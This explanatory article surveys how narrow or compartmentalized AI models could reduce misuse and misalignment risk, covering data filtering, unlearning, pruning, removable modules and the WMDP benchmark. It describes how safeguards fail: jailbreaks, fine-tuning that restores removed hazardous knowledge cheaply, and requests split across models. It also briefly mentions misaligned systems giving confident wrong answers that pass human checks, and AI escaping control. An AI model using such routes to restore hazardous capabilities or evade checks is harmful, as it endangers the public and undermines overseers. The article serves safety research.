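# Narrow, compartmentalized AI models versus general models as a safety strategy

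## What it means to divide AI capabilities among narrow models

Dividing AI capabilities among narrow models is a proposed way to make AI safer. Developers keep certain abilities apart so that no single system or user has a dangerous combination of them. For example, a coding assistant might run on a large model trained on much of the public internet, including virology papers, so it can answer advanced questions about viruses as well as write and repair software. Another assistant might write software about as well, but its developer left virology out of the training data or removed that knowledge from the model afterwards. Programmers would hardly notice the difference, but the second assistant would be less useful to someone who wanted help with a biological weapon.

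Most of today's assistants resemble the one that has virology knowledge. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) observe that the most competent AI systems in any one domain are general systems that do fairly well in every domain, and that coding assistants contain a great deal of knowledge that programming doesn't require. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 independent experts.

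### Narrow models, general models and capability profiles

A general model is trained on broad data, and people can use it for many unrelated tasks. A narrow model, as this section uses the term, is competent in one domain and lacks most abilities outside it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines narrow AI more loosely, as AI for one task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking search results or playing chess. That definition is too loose for safety purposes because a company can give a general model a single job. A customer-service chatbot that runs on another company's general model may only handle refunds, but it still has the model's other abilities. Few language models would meet the stricter definition. As Michaud and colleagues note, developers usually make a domain-specific model by training a general one further on the domain. This adds skill in the domain but isn't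 meant to remove other abilities.

The boundary between narrow and general models is not sharp. The same international assessment counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to several other tasks in molecular biology. A narrow model can also still be dangerous. If a model were competent only in virology, its developer would still have to guard it. The strategy only keeps the virology capability in a known place, away from the models that everybody uses. Such a place is a compartment, meaning a model, or part of one, that holds a capability apart from the others.

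*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) defines terms for these differences. Informally, a capability is the ability to perform a particular type of task, and a capability profile is a collection of capabilities. The formal definition numbers the bodies of training data from 1 to N. Number 1 is the core (general text and common programming languages, for instance), and each of the others covers one sensitive or specialized subject. A profile S is any subset of {1, …, N} that includes 1. A model fits the profile if it predicts text well on every body of data in S and badly on all the others. Since every profile includes the core, there are 2^(N−1) possible profiles, so a core with four other subjects allows 16. The profiles of the two coding assistants differ by one subject.

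### Misuse and misalignment

People who want to divide capabilities are concerned about two dangers, misuse and misalignment. Misuse is harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to bring about, such as an attack on a country's infrastructure. Misalignment is a system pursuing aims that its developers and users did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, treats the user as the adversary in misuse and the AI system as the adversary in misalignment. One of its examples of misalignment is a system that gives confident answers that pass human checks, even though the system has information showing that they are wrong.

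They also distinguish structural risks, which arise when several people, organizations or AI systems interact and which no change to any one of them would have prevented. They leave these risks out of their plan, but the risks are harder to leave out when dividing capabilities among narrow models, because this replaces one system with several that interact.

If a model contains no knowledge of virology, users can't extract any with clever prompts, so narrow models limit misuse directly. The argument that they reduce the risk of misalignment takes more steps. Michaud and colleagues suggest that narrow systems may be easier to understand and verify. More speculatively, they add that a collection of narrow tools may be less likely to escape human control, because operating autonomously in the world takes a broad range of skills.

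### Pretraining, fine-tuning and open weights

Where a developer can cut off a capability depends on how the model acquired it. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (the weights) that turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. The text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model gets its broad base of knowledge in pretraining, when the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips.

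Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it to turn a pretrained model into an assistant, to improve its performance in a particular domain, and to teach it to refuse harmful requests. Teaching a model to refuse does not remove its hazardous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) points out that attackers can get past refusal training with specially built prompts, or "jailbreaks". Even if a developer keeps hazardous text out of pretraining, a user who can fine-tune the model may add the missing knowledge.

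How much of this an outsider can do depends on how the developer releases the model. Anyone can download open weights, whereas closed weights stay on the developer's servers and users can only send requests and see the replies. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, its safeguards are easier to remove, and people can run it where no one is monitoring. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. If a developer divides capabilities through server rules, such as limits on who may ask about viruses, those rules don't apply to a downloaded copy. The copy lacks a capability only if the weights lack it, and the new owner has unlimited time to try to add it.

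### Four kinds of compartmentalization

The word "compartmentalization" covers four arrangements that protect against different things.

The simplest way to divide capabilities is to train separate models. For each capability profile, the developer removes the subjects the model should lack from the training data (data filtering) and pretrains a new network on the rest. Roland and colleagues call this a gold standard for controlling access, because a model that never saw the material is hard to coax or retrain into producing it. The main purpose is to prevent misuse, though the argument about misalignment also applies if each model stays limited. This approach is expensive because each profile needs its own pretraining run, and building one leading system from scratch already costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

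A single network with removable parts can approximate a set of separately trained models with less compute. Roland and colleagues added small modules to a network before pretraining, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp (a stand-in for a company's private code). During training they steered most of what the network learned about each subject into that subject's module. Switching off the virology module then gives roughly the model that data filtering would have given, and a single training run can supply all 16 profiles. This too is a defense against misuse, but it works only to the extent that knowledge of a subject ends up in its module and not in the shared parts of the network.

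A developer can also keep one general model and limit what each user can access. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes that providers refuse borderline requests by default but open particular categories of knowledge to verified users. One category of biology might require proof of identity, and a more sensitive one might require a biosafety certificate. Software would classify each output before the user sees it. Shah and colleagues likewise describe restricting models with dangerous capabilities to vetted groups and uses. These restrictions are meant to prevent misuse by unvetted users while keeping the model useful to people such as vaccine researchers. They do little about misalignment, since the full model still runs.

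Such controls can be broad or selective. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on giving cyber defenders better access to AI than attackers, contrasts controls on everything a model does with controls on its cyber capabilities alone. Broad controls are more readily available but have more side effects, and some selective controls still need research. Developers can also create user tiers by removing knowledge from the public version of a model. Li and colleagues suggest giving the public a model that has gone through unlearning (further training meant to remove knowledge from a trained model) and keeping the unrestricted model for approved users such as security professionals and virologists.

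The last arrangement applies inside a larger system, where several models, or several copies of one model, work on a task with tools such as a web browser and a file store. The designer limits what each one may see and do. This follows the rule of least privilege. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), the source of its standard statement, states that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason was that the rule limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of privileged programs that can interact in unplanned ways, and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects abuse. They gave the military's need-to-know rule as an example.

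Another of their principles, separation of privilege, is even closer to splitting up a dangerous capability. If a lock needs two keys and different people hold them, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. They also defined the extreme case, complete isolation, in which no information or control can pass between compartments. Models that work together cannot be isolated to that degree, because some information or control has to pass between them, and an orchestrator (a person or a system) has to divide the task, assign the parts and assemble the results.

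For AI agents, meaning systems that plan and act with little supervision, Casper and colleagues extend least privilege from fixed permissions to permissions that follow the current task, with explicit authorization for any increase. This is meant to keep an agent from acquiring or using capabilities beyond what the task requires. Government bodies in Singapore and China recommend the principle, though it is not yet enforceable regulation. OpenAI's Codex coding agents, for example, start with network access off and can edit files only in the active workspace. Such limits contain mistakes and restrict what a hijacked or misaligned agent can reach, but they do not remove knowledge from the model, so a coding agent that cannot open a web page may still be able to answer a question about viruses.

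A system may be called compartmentalized whether it lacks a capability or only blocks access to it. Filters and refusals leave the capability in the weights, where a determined user may still be able to access it. Separate training and removable modules are attempts to make the capability absent.

### What the WMDP benchmark measures

A common test in this field for whether a model lacks hazardous knowledge is WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry built by Li and colleagues. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. The questions are a proxy because a public list of truly dangerous facts would help attackers. They cover knowledge that leads up to the hazardous material, borders on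 it or forms a component of it, and the team removed whatever its experts flagged as sensitive.

Sources differ on the size of the test. The original paper reports 4,157 questions, while *ICCU* (2026), a paper on suppressing chosen knowledge in language models, lists 3,668: 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry.

A model that can't answer any of the questions scores about 25% by picking at random, so 25% is the baseline for no knowledge. If a model can answer a fraction k of the questions and picks evenly at random on the rest, its expected score is k + (1 − k)/4. Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model in the original experiments, scored 65.5% on biology, so k is about 0.54. Its 42.9% on cybersecurity gives a k of about 0.24. These estimates are rough because real models can also improve their odds with partial knowledge.

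Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse, but one with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to put the pieces of knowledge together in the right sequence. To check whether the public questions are a good proxy for hazardous knowledge, they used 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. Two models did about as well on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This result is encouraging, but it covers only two models.

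A model can score low on a subject and still hold knowledge that its answers do not show. Researchers therefore add a recovery test, in which they fine-tune the model on the removed subject and see how easily the capability returns. They also check whether the removal harmed other capabilities, using a general test such as MMLU, which has roughly 14,000 questions in 57 subjects.

### Where the idea comes from, and what would make it work

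The idea comes from both computer security and AI safety. Least privilege was already standard advice for operating systems when AI researchers adopted it, and need-to-know rules apply the same principle to people doing secret work. Eric Drexler proposed building advanced AI as a set of bounded services, and Anthony Aguirre has argued for "tool AI" instead of autonomous general systems. The technical methods are more recent. Researchers had proposed filtering hazardous text out of pretraining data by 2021, and work on removable modules followed within a few years.

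Whether dividing capabilities among narrow models makes AI safer depends partly on whether dangerous capabilities can be separated from wanted ones. Some of the knowledge used to make vaccines, for example, can also be used to make biological weapons. Roland and colleagues accept that when a dangerous capability and a wanted one overlap heavily, there may be no way to separate them cleanly.

Dividing capabilities among narrow models may not reduce risk if someone combines them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can sometimes get harmful material out of a single model with safeguards by breaking a request into smaller steps. With several narrow models, they could send each step to a different one.

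It is unclear whether anyone would pay to divide capabilities among narrow models when one general model can serve every kind of customer. The removable modules avoid the cost of repeated training, but putting them into production would still take significant effort, and Roland and colleagues expect that leading developers may prefer to avoid the added complexity.

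## Three ways to make a narrow model

A developer can make a narrow model by training a new network on data from only one domain, training one on broad data with the dangerous subjects removed, or cutting down a finished general model. The first two methods need a new pretraining run, which is expensive. The third costs less, but the developer has to remove knowledge the network already has, which researchers have found hard to do thoroughly.

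### Training only on narrow data

The simplest way to make a model that only writes software is to train it only on software. This works if the network can learn that skill without learning others first. Michaud and colleagues used an artificial task to show that networks sometimes can't do this.

The task is to compute parity, which is whether a group of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. Each example has 64 task bits and four control bits. Each control bit corresponds to a subtask with its own four positions among the 64. When one control bit is on, the correct answer is the parity of the four bits in that subtask's positions. When all four are on, it is the parity of all 16 bits in the four subtasks' positions. The network gets only examples and answers, so it has to learn which positions matter.

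They trained small networks, with two hidden layers of 128 neurons each, from 40 random starting points. When the data contained the four subtasks and the combined task in equal parts, 27 of the 40 networks learned the combined task within two billion examples, and those 27 usually needed fewer than 200 million. When the data contained only the combined task, none of the 40 learned it. Extra practice on the combined task can't explain the difference, since that task made up only a fifth of the mixed data.

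Learning the 16-bit task directly is hard because a network that has found 15 of the 16 positions still does no better than a coin toss. The missing bit changes the answer half the time, so training gets almost no signal that it is on the right track. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. A network doesn't try these one by one, but the numbers give an idea of how much harder the large problem is. Once the network can solve the four subtasks, the combined task becomes easy, because the parity of the 16 bits is the parity of the four subtask answers. For example, the answers 1, 0, 1 and 1 contain three ones, so the combined answer is odd.

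If this explanation is right, a second hidden layer should help, since it can combine what the first layer has computed. Networks with two hidden layers did learn much faster than networks with one hidden layer, where 19 out of 40 succeeded. But even with one hidden layer, networks did better when the data included the subtasks, so broad training must also help in some other way.

If real skills build on one another like this, a developer might have to train a model broadly to make it good at one narrow job. Michaud and colleagues think this may partly explain why general models do so well at narrow tasks. However, they call their task "fairly contrived" and don't know whether real tasks show effects this strong. They also point out that some domains don't require broad training. A self-driving car, for example, doesn't need to learn from a large body of general text. Neither does a protein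 language model, which learns from sequences of amino acids much as chatbots learn from text. It is less clear whether a coding assistant can do without broad training, because its users describe what they want in ordinary language and write programs about everything from taxes to medicine.

Narrow training doesn't make a model harmless. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that a drug-discovery model generated designs for toxic molecules when they directed it toward toxicity instead of away from it.

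### Filtering dangerous subjects out of broad data

Data filtering keeps most of the breadth of a general model. The developer scores each document for how likely it is to contain the unwanted subject, drops those that score above a threshold, and pretrains on the rest. A lower threshold removes more of the subject but also more harmless text.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest public tests of filtering training data. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), on 550 billion tokens. To keep the models from learning the kind of biology that the WMDP questions cover, they had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then flagged every training document that contained two or more of the terms. Their strong filter dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the documents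 in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase. A weaker version passed the flagged documents from the final phase to a small classifier, which cleared nearly half of them. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. Measuring the knowledge they had lost was harder. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, so a model could beat the 25% expected from random guessing without knowing any biology. They dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the list of options. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version. They retained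 some ability on the multiple-choice questions, though less than the unfiltered model.

Any network can learn a subject from enough material, so O'Brien and colleagues then tested how much training their models needed to recover the removed biology. They fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about it, in about 10,000 steps, each of which adjusts the network's weights once after processing a batch of examples. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted relearning the material for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the best of those safeguards.

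O'Brien and colleagues also tested circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. Fine-tuning the model on Wikipedia articles could undo the safeguard, even though the articles didn't contain the hazardous knowledge. The same training didn't change the filtered models' scores, presumably because they had no hazardous knowledge to recover.

Still, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 10,000 steps of training cost only about $50 in rented chip time. Full recovery may cost more, because Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues treat 10,000 steps as enough to restore the lost ability, whereas O'Brien and colleagues report that their models resisted that much training. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably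 run thousands, but they think the main obstacle would be finding good training text. Assembling it could take expert help and tens of thousands of dollars, and truly hazardous material might be harder to collect than the milder documents in their experiment.

They also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching the models false biology. They used a language model to rewrite the 24,453 documents that had supplied the key terms, adding errors, and mixed the false versions into the final phase of training. This didn't clearly help, and it often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

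Anthropic got a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of a model described only as medium-sized. Its score on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model's lead over chance fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Its performance on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly. This is weak evidence about what filtering would do to a leading model, because even the unfiltered model scored not far above chance. Chen and colleagues also didn't run a recovery test.

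Their work does show how easily a filter can go wrong. They compared several classifiers on harmful and harmless documents written by a language model. The classifier that did best was a poor filter. When they used it to double-check what another classifier had flagged, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than a model trained without filtering. They think real training documents may differ too much from the artificial ones.

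Commercial developers say little about their filters. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of its open-weight model, gpt-oss. However, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) cites a study that found filtering ineffective for that model. It adds that comparison is difficult because developers often don't disclose how much data they removed. Some new models don't have such filters yet. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers removed sexual content and sensitive personal data, and plan to add filters for individual harms.

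### Filtering words instead of documents

Dropping whole documents is crude, because a single document can contain both hazardous and useful text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. In one version, they left the flagged tokens in the network's input but did not train it to predict them. In another, they replaced those tokens with a placeholder, so the input never included them.

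The models, which ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities, so the researchers used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping biology. They measured the effect by how much less computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, it was over 7,000 times less with the placeholder method and about 30 times less when the researchers dropped whole documents. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Compared with unfiltered models, they did slightly worse in biology and about as well in other subjects.

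Filtering also had a larger effect on larger models. This is encouraging, because one worry is that a large model might learn a subject from the few passages a filter misses. Rathi and Radford don't rule this out for models much larger than theirs. They also found that even a small increase in labeling errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but the model then gets worse at everything else.

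In their recovery test, they compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal handling of a subject. They measured how much medical text each model had to train on to match an unfiltered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained with placeholders needed 13 times as much text as the RMU model, while the model trained without the flagged documents needed only 1.5 times as much. That advantage for document filtering is much smaller than the one O'Brien and colleagues reported, though the two teams used different subjects, model sizes and safeguards. How well a filter withstands retraining probably depends heavily on how precisely it removes the subject.

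### Biology models trained without viruses

Developers have also filtered the training data of specialized biology models, many of which they release with open weights. For example, the developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out viruses that infect human cells, which weakened its predictions about human viruses (*The time window before biological AI spreads*). Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* that modest fine-tuning restored part of what the model lacked.

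Nobody had trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it was hard to say how much the filter had achieved. Maiwald and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of filter by training matched pairs of protein models, with and without viral proteins in the data, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. One test measured how well a model's predictions about mutations agreed with laboratory results. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered models' predictions improved for both viral and non-viral proteins. The filtered models made 99% of that improvement on non-viral proteins but only 36% of it on viral ones.

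However, fine-tuning on the filtered-out proteins restored almost all the lost performance, for no more than about $80 in chip time even with the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. Larger models also needed more fine-tuning relative to the length of their pretraining, the opposite of what Rathi and Radford found for language models.

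The dollar costs here are not very different from the estimate for *Deep Ignorance*. The data differ more, because most of the relevant protein sequences are public, whereas assembling a good collection of hazardous text would take expertise. Maiwald and colleagues therefore suggest also controlling access to the data or the models. One of their results supports controlling data. When they removed only some families of viruses, the model mostly got worse at those families, so it could not easily make up for the missing data by learning from related viruses. But they trained only one model of each kind and measured skill with viral proteins rather than the ability to cause harm.

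### Which subjects filtering can remove

Filtering seems to work better for bodies of knowledge than for behavior. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering out a whole field of science or engineering has a longer-lasting effect than filtering out toxic language, compliance with harmful requests, or niche scientific topics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar distinction between broad domains of knowledge and narrower behaviors.

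O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because scientific facts are precise, so a model can learn them only from the small share of documents that contain them. A model doesn't need precise knowledge to be rude or to try to help with a harmful request, so it can pick up these tendencies almost anywhere. Some models trained without toxic text were easier to provoke into bad behavior after safety training, possibly because they had learned less about what to avoid. Virology is therefore a better candidate for filtering than toxicity. Cybersecurity is harder to place because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate offensive from defensive knowledge.

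### Cutting a general model down

Filtering is no use to a developer whose general model already exists. The developer can instead prune the model, distill it, or apply unlearning.

Pruning deletes the parts of a network that matter least for the target task. To find them, a researcher can switch off one neuron at a time and measure how much the model's errors on that task change. After deleting the least important neurons, the researcher usually trains the remaining network a little more to recover lost performance. Distillation trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The student learns the probability that the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which is more informative than the correct token alone.

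Michaud and colleagues compared these methods on the narrow task of predicting the text of Python programs. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B, an open-weight model from Meta with about a billion parameters, and then trained it further on Python. They also trained new networks from scratch on Python and distilled others from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. For a given final size and amount of training text, the pruned models predicted Python best. Pruning also worked best in a smaller experiment on recognizing handwritten even digits. A developer who already has a general model can therefore probably get a small specialized model with less training by pruning it than by training a new one.

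That doesn't mean the specialist is narrow. Michaud and colleagues measured how well the pruned language models handled Python, but not what else they could still do. Another of their findings suggests that pruning had not separated Python from the models' other skills. When they deleted parts of the network at random and then retrained it, it handled Python about as well as when they had deleted the parts that mattered least for Python. If Python skills were in one set of neurons and everything else in another, the choice of which parts to delete should have made a difference.

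### Why skills resist clean removal

Nothing in particular makes a network keep each skill in its own neurons. One popular explanation for why skills share neurons is that the network has to represent more features than it has neurons. Suppose a layer with 100 neurons has to represent 1,000 features of a text, such as whether it is in French or mentions a disease. There can't be one neuron for each feature, so each feature becomes a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. Deleting a neuron then slightly damages many features without completely removing any.

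Michaud and colleagues tested removal on the parity task by training networks on two unrelated groups of subtasks, each with its own combined task. They then deleted as many neurons as they could while still being able to restore performance on the first combined task with a little retraining. Often they could also restore some performance on the second, which they had meant to remove. The results varied a lot between networks, and in some, deleting neurons removed the second task completely.

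They got cleaner removal by training the network further before pruning it. This training covered only the wanted task and added a penalty for using many neurons. For each neuron, the penalty takes the square root of the sum of its squared weights, and then adds up the results:

R(θ) = Σ_g √(Σ_{i∈g} θ_i²)

Here θ is the weights and g is the group of weights belonging to one neuron. The penalty pushes the weights of unneeded neurons toward zero as a group, so the network does the wanted task with fewer neurons and loses the others. After this training and pruning, Michaud and colleagues couldn't restore the unwanted task at all. In the Llama model, however, the penalty made predictions slightly worse, and simple pruning followed by retraining seemed more efficient. They didn't test whether the penalty removed unwanted skills from that model. Developers can also decide during pretraining where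 the network will store each subject, as Roland and colleagues do with their removable modules.

### Unlearning and what remains in the weights

Unlearning methods change the model's weights without necessarily deleting anything. One method trains the model to make more errors on the unwanted subject while keeping its errors low on everything else. Another trains it to spread its predictions evenly over all possible next tokens whenever the subject comes up. A third, RMU, pushes the model's internal activity on the subject in a random direction.

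Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a model that behaves as if it had never learned a subject has lost its knowledge of it. They trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs, on both Korean and English text, until the two behaved almost identically. No unlearning method that works on a model's outputs could do better. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster, because its weights still contained knowledge of Korean that no longer showed in its outputs.

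They also trained a new network, starting from random weights, to copy the same outputs. When they fine-tuned this network on Korean, it learned about as slowly as the English-only model. They found the same pattern in arithmetic, where multiplication and division were the unwanted skills. A recovery test is therefore most informative when it includes a model that never learned the subject. If the supposedly cleaned model learns faster than that one, it probably still had some of the knowledge. Lee and colleagues also repeated the fine-tuning at several learning rates and took the highest recovery as the result, because an attacker could do the same.

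This suggests a way to make unlearning last longer. The developer first applies an ordinary unlearning method, then distills the resulting model (the teacher) into a new network (the student). The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it mostly doesn't acquire knowledge that no longer affects them. In the experiments, students were much slower to relearn the unwanted skill, and some were nearly as resistant as models trained on filtered data. Students were less resistant when the initial unlearning was poor.

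Training a student from scratch is expensive, although many developers already distill their models to make them cheaper to run. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried damaging the old network and repairing it by distillation, instead of starting with a completely new one. The weights of the damaged network are

(1 − α) × the old weights + αβ × random noise,

where α sets how much of the old network to discard and β sets the strength of the noise. At α = 0 nothing changes, while α = 1 and β = 1 give a new random network. At its strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as retraining on perfectly filtered data did, with 60 to 80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering has to sort all of it. These figures come from the language and arithmetic experiments, in which the models were far smaller than commercial ones.

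Researchers continue to improve unlearning without distillation. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) describes how to update whole matrices of weights together instead of adjusting each weight separately. To test relearning, the researchers made models forget a tenth of a dataset, then fine-tuned them on a tenth of the forgotten material. The forgotten answers were harder to extract than after ordinary unlearning, and with one method the model stayed close to a model that had never seen them. An attacker with more of the forgotten data might recover more of the answers.

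### Refusing to answer and not knowing

When a model gives no useful answer about a dangerous subject, the user can't tell whether it is refusing, whether unlearning has kept the knowledge out of its outputs, or whether it never learned the subject.

In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue that researchers use the word "unlearning" too broadly. They would reserve it for methods that produce a model nearly indistinguishable from one trained on the same data without the part to be forgotten. Many studies instead count a subject as forgotten when the model stops giving the right answers, a test it can pass by refusing every question. By the stricter standard, a lower WMDP score shows only that the model has become worse at answering the questions. Yoon and colleagues cite studies in which supposedly forgotten material came back when researchers rephrased a question, asked it in another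 language, or compressed the model's weights to save memory.

The distinction matters most for open-weight models. EleutherAI argues in its *Deep Ignorance* announcement that suppressing knowledge after training is a plausible safeguard only when users must go through the developer's interface.

One drawback of ignorance is that a model may still talk about subjects it knows nothing about. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. A developer would normally want such a model to decline the question, which it may be able to learn to do without understanding the subject. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the ordinary ones. It seems to have learned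 to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones, which is easier than judging whether a question is dangerous. The model whose training data had whole documents removed did much worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

A filtered model can also use hazardous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and reason about information they hadn't learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues expect this extra help to be limited, since anyone who can find the right document could use it without a model. A model might still save that person time or explain what they don't understand. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models stopped them from answering correctly even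 with the abstract. But when the team both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstracts, every defense failed, including filtering combined with circuit breaking.

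## One network with removable modules

Developers can decide before pretraining which part of the network will store knowledge of a dangerous subject, then delete that part from any copy that should not have it. This is an alternative to filtering the subject out or unlearning it later.

### Steering what a network learns into one place

A network learns from a piece of text in two passes. In the forward pass, it predicts each next token. In the backward pass, the training program works out how a small change in each weight would affect the error. The program uses these values, called the gradient, to adjust the weights. Normally any text can change any weight, so what a network learns about viruses spreads through the whole network.

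*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed blocking parts of the gradient depending on the text. In one experiment, the researchers added extra neurons to a small language model and trained it on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned trees or forests. Selected tokens in the forest stories mainly changed the extra neurons, which the researchers deleted after training. When all the forest stories were labeled, a model trained without them was the hardest to retrain on them. With only some labeled, gradient routing removed more of the model's ability on forest stories than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at other stories.

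A filter misses the forest stories that nobody labeled, so the whole network learns from them. Gradient routing can do better in this case because the extra neurons already respond to forests. They help predict the unlabeled stories, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. They saw a sign of it in a larger model, where they routed only the word "California" to one position in the network's internal activity. Afterwards, the words most closely tied to that position included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

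Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter variant, selective gradient masking, in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and, in every layer, reserved a few neurons and one attention head (a component that relates tokens to one another) for biology. On articles labeled as biology, the whole network made the predictions, but training changed only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so the rest of the network learned to work without them. They trained on the remaining articles normally. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

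For any given level of general performance, the resulting model was worse at biology than a model trained without the biology articles, and worse even than one trained without the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment as well. In a recovery test, it needed 92 million tokens of biology to catch up with an unfiltered model. The two filtered models needed 85 and 92 million, and a model that had gone through the unlearning method RMU needed only 13 million. The method required about 5% more computation to reach the same general performance.

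Shilov and colleagues also measured how much knowledge from unlabeled text leaks into the rest of the network. They trained a model on English and Spanish stories, with a fifth of the Spanish text unlabeled, then tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. The rest of the network learned about as much Spanish from those 144 million unlabeled tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% as many. The leak got smaller as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

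### How GRAM trains its modules

Both methods were tests of removing one subject at a time. In work at AE Studio, done in collaboration with Anthropic, Roland and colleagues developed a method for several subjects, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). Every layer of a language model contains a large block of neurons, which they call the core. Next to it they added a much smaller block, or module, for each sensitive subject. The output of the layer is

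h_out = Σ_i m_i E_i(h_in)

Here h_in is the list of numbers that enters the layer, E_1 is the core, and E_2 to E_N are the modules. Each m_i is 1 if E_i is on and 0 if it is off, and m_1 is always 1. If only the virology module is on, the layer adds that module's output to the core's. The label on the text determines which modules are on during training, and the developer decides afterwards.

Suppose the next batch of training text is ordinary web pages, which makes it a core batch:

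1. The training program switches on the core. With a set probability (0.2 in the main test), it also switches on one module chosen at random.
2. The active blocks predict the text together.
3. The program adjusts all the active blocks, along with the weights that every subject shares, such as the attention heads.

The random module prepares the core for use with modules attached. In a test on children's stories, when the probability was 0, the model handled ordinary stories noticeably worse with a module on than with all modules off. When the probability was 1, the core came to depend on a module and did badly without one.

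If the next batch is virology papers, it is an auxiliary batch:

1. The program switches on the core and the virology module, and leaves the other modules off.
2. The two blocks predict the text together, so the module can build on what the core knows about English and general science.
3. The program always adjusts the virology module. It adjusts the core and the other shared weights only with a certain probability, the spread probability, which was 0.5 in the main test.

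A low spread probability keeps virology out of the core. Raising it lets the core learn whatever is generally useful in virology papers, but also leaves more virology in the model after the developer deletes the module. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the strict version, in which the general weights stay frozen whenever the model learns from dual-use text, though in the main test they were frozen only about half the time.

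### The compute ratio

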